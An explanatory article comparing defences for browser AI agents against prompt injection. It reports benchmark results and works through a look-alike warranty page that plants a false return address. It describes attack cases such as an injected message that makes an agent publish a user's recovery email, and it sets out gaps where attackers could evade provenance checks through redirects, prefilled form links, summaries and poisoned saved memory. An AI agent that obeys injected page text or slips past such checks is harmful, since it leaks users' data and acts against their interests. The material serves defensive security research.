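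Clicking, submitting or navigating on a trusted origin requires P_T, because the user may have an account there. The same actions on an untrusted origin require either P_T or P_F, as does typing into a form on any site without submitting it. If an action doesn't meet its requirement, SPIDES asks the user. It always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

The choice between P_T and P_F lets the agent send private data anywhere if nothing untrusted has influenced it. This is reasonable when a user asks the agent to give a repair shop their address, but it doesn't protect a user who has named the wrong shop.

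### What the MicroNet tests found

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between origins, and 56 attacks. The attacks come from hostile websites, from posts on trusted sites and from embedded frames such as advertisements.

In 50 of the attacks, the hostile text was an instruction, and the researchers assumed the model would obey it. As soon as the text reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's chosen actions with the attacker's, so a model couldn't pass by ignoring the instruction. The other six attacks changed data that the task relied on. For these, the researchers used the models' real responses because they couldn't work out in advance what an attacker would make the model do.

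They compared SPIDES with SOPGuard and with UCM, short for untrusted content masking, by Nikolić and colleagues. UCM hides the same untrusted text but lets the quarantined model pass simple values, such as a number, back to the main model. The researchers also built an extended version, UCM+, in which the quarantined model can write free text but the main model never sees it. The ranges cover five models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

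| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |
| UCM+ | 0% | Fewer than SPIDES on every model |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 43–68% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58–93% |
| None | 57–96% | 58–91% |

(The study reports results separately by type of task and type of attack. The whole-number ranges combine those results.)

UCM stopped every injected instruction, but 43% to 63% of the attacks that altered data got through, because a false number can mislead the main model just as a false sentence can. UCM+ blocked every attack, as did SPIDES, but SPIDES completed more tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5, for example, SPIDES completed about 82% of the tasks and UCM+ about 72%, largely because an agent using SPIDES can look at a hidden value when it needs to.

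SOPGuard did badly here because it checks only transfers between origins. In one attack, a private message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Both pages had the same origin, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile page but blocked the click that would have saved it.

SPIDES asks the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard and none for UCM and UCM+. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of running the models, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task. When the researchers made the other systems ask for approval wherever they would otherwise fall short of SPIDES' guarantees, SPIDES completed more tasks with up to eight approvals each than SOPGuard or UCM did on every model.

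These results assume that the user approves every safe request and rejects every unsafe one, and that every label is correct. The researchers labelled every site in MicroNet themselves, but real companies would have to add the labels and keep them correct as pages changed. If the camera maker forgot to label its forum comments, SPIDES would treat them as the maker's own words.

### The camera example over three pages

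Suppose the user wants the camera repaired under warranty. The agent lands on a look-alike page, maker-help.example/warranty, which gives false terms and a false return address for the repaired camera. That page links to the real repair page on help.maker.example, which links to the repair form. The agent goes to the form and enters the return address from the look-alike page.

The user's SPIDES list includes https://help.maker.example but not the look-alike, and the agent has read no private data. The two systems would act as follows:

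| What the agent does | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the look-alike's page | Saves the text with the look-alike's origin | Hides the text; when the agent asks to see it, marks the context as untrusted |
| Clicks the link to the maker's repair page | No check | Allows it, because no private data can leak |
| Clicks through to the form | No check | Asks the user, because the context is untrusted |
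| Types in the return address | Asks the user, because the origins differ | Allows it, because the address is public |
| Submits the form | No check | Asks the user |

SOPGuard prompts the user once, at the most useful moment, with a warning that names both maker-help.example and help.maker.example. But it would have given no warning if the model had wrongly attributed the address to the maker's page. SPIDES doesn't rely on the model to report what it used, but its label records only that the context is untrusted, so the label alone can't show the user which site was responsible.

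CaMeL could tag the false return address with its source, and a policy could block it from being entered in the form. The link also came from the look-alike, so CaMeL could tag it too and apply a policy before opening it. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets and ceLLMate could keep the agent off the look-alike but wouldn't record that the address came from there.

The result changes if the look-alike hosts the form itself. Suppose the user typed their home address into the original request. SOPGuard attaches origins only to text the agent reads from pages, so the address has no origin, and the agent may type it into the look-alike's form without a warning. SPIDES would also allow this if it labelled the request as in MicroNet, where user requests are trusted and public. If the agent had read the address from the user's private account page on the maker's site, both systems would normally stop and ask.

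### Clicks that lead to redirects

SPIDES checks only an action's immediate target, so it doesn't cover redirects that follow a click. The target of a click is the origin of the clicked element, so clicking the search result counts as an action on search.example. If the user trusts that origin and nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, SPIDES allows the click, and the redirects to short.example, maker.example and maker-help.example happen without another check.

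SPIDES still labels the returned text correctly because it uses the landing page's own origin, so the false warranty comes back hidden and untrusted. Of the four labelling rules, both SPIDES and SOPGuard use the final-origin rule for text, but neither keeps a label for the choice of page.

This matters if the look-alike supplies the link that opens the maker's real repair form with the attacker's return address already filled in. If the agent clicks that link while the look-alike's text is still hidden, it has seen nothing untrusted, so its context stays trusted under the published rules. The address then appears on a page from help.maker.example, where any part without a mark counts as trusted, so the agent could submit the form without asking the user.

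SOPGuard would miss this too, because the agent doesn't type the address. A short link would also hide the prefilled address.

SPIDES also applies the weaker of its two tests to the click on the look-alike, because the element is on an untrusted origin, even though the request ends up at a site where the user is logged in. Zverev and colleagues leave cross-site request forgery out of their threat model and assume that websites defend themselves against it. That assumption covers a link that changes something as soon as it opens, but it helps less here, where the agent opens a harmless form and then submits it with the user's authority.

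SPIDES could close much of this gap by adding the link supplier's label to the context when the agent follows a link. The agent would then need approval to submit any form reached through an untrusted page, the same tradeoff that the two-label rule makes for forms. A browser could also recheck the policy at each redirect, as Chrome does with its own rules.

### Labels lost in summaries and saved memory

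During long tasks, an agent has to summarize its history, which can separate a fact from its source. "Repairs take two weeks; send the camera to 12 Dock Road" might combine a sentence from the maker with an address from the look-alike. Labelling the whole summary as untrusted is safe but makes the maker's sentence less useful. Ahn and Lee point out that attaching a source reference to a generated summary doesn't establish where its content came from. They suggest treating the source as unknown and asking for approval again unless the software has tracked what went into the summary.

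The agent could avoid part of the problem by summarising each source separately. The summaries of the look-alike's page and the maker's page would then each have their own label. This uses more model calls and works less well when the task is to compare the two pages.

Saved memory extends the problem to later conversations. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals a fictional user named Alice liked. It listed seven, collected from pages on different sites. They describe how an attacker could exploit this without prompt injection. A user visits a phishing site that imitates their bank and shows a false phone number. The agent may recognise the site as fake at the time, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, it gives the false one.

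The researchers showed that several products combine information across sites, but they didn't carry out the phishing attack. They did see Atlas mix up the contents of pages after asking it to remember each one by name.

The same could happen with the camera if the agent saved "camera repairs: 555-0199" without a source. In a later conversation, the agent couldn't tell that the number came from maker-help.example. The software should save the page's provenance record and label with each memory, and restore the label whenever the agent recalls that memory. It should treat older memories that have no recorded source as untrusted.

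Software can also keep a label for too long or drop it too early. Ahn and Lee's monitor keeps a record of untrusted apps for 60 seconds, whatever task the agent is doing. In their single test of this, it flagged an unrelated task that began soon after the agent had read outside content. The monitor then deletes the record when the time is up, even though the app's text may still be in the model's context. A label should last as long as the text and anything derived from it.

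### Labels that go stale

Chromium rechecks a tab's origin just before the agent acts, because another page may have loaded in the meantime. Trust labels can become outdated in the same way, because the old page's label would describe text that is no longer in the tab.

On Android, the agent may not get a correct label in the first place. Many apps display web pages through a component called WebView, and agents often read the screen through Android's accessibility service. Ahn and Lee displayed a page containing a frame from a second origin. In the fields they inspected, the service reported the app that displayed the text but not the text's origin, so an agent couldn't tell the page's text from the frame's.

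They then modified a browser to supply the missing origins. When someone selected text, the software saved it with its document and origin, and gave the agent a reference to that record. They tested two kinds of reference. A snapshot always refers to the text as it was when selected. A live reference is valid only while the same document stays loaded.

| What happened after the selection | Snapshot | Live reference |
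|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Accepted | Accepted |
| A new document loaded from the same origin | Accepted | Rejected |
| A new document loaded from another origin | Accepted | Rejected |
| The text changed without a new document | Accepted | Accepted |

The second row shows why comparing origins isn't enough. The maker's current terms and its 2019 terms could load one after the other from help.maker.example, and a check of the origin alone would treat them as the same page.

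In the last row, the live reference failed. The researchers had tried to detect such changes by comparing hashes, but their software looked up the wrong element after the page updated. The damage was limited because both kinds of reference sent the saved text rather than the altered version. The researchers ran each condition only once or twice, on an emulator and with a simulated user approval, so these results show how the design behaves but don't measure its reliability.

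The right kind of reference depends on the task. An agent quoting the warranty should use a snapshot and give its date. Before submitting the repair form, it should check that the same document is still loaded and that its fields haven't changed since the user approved them.

### Testing labels across redirects

Current benchmarks provide little evidence of whether any of this works after a redirect. In SOPBench's main tests, the agent visits one page and then another, so a system could get a perfect score without keeping any record of a redirect chain. Zverev and colleagues compare MicroNet with four other security benchmarks for browser agents, including SOPBench, by the kind of data a task needs, whether data crosses origins, and the attacker's goal and method. Their comparison has no category for the number or kind of redirects, and neither SOPBench nor MicroNet groups its tests that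 way.

A suitable benchmark could lead agents to the same landing page through zero to four redirects. It would vary who chose the destination and whether each redirect used a status code, a meta refresh or a script. After the agent summarised the page, saved a memory and opened a form, the benchmark would check whether the software still recorded the correct origin of each value and who chose the page. It would need to include harmless redirect chains, such as newsletter links, because a system that labelled every redirected page as untrusted would otherwise get a perfect score.
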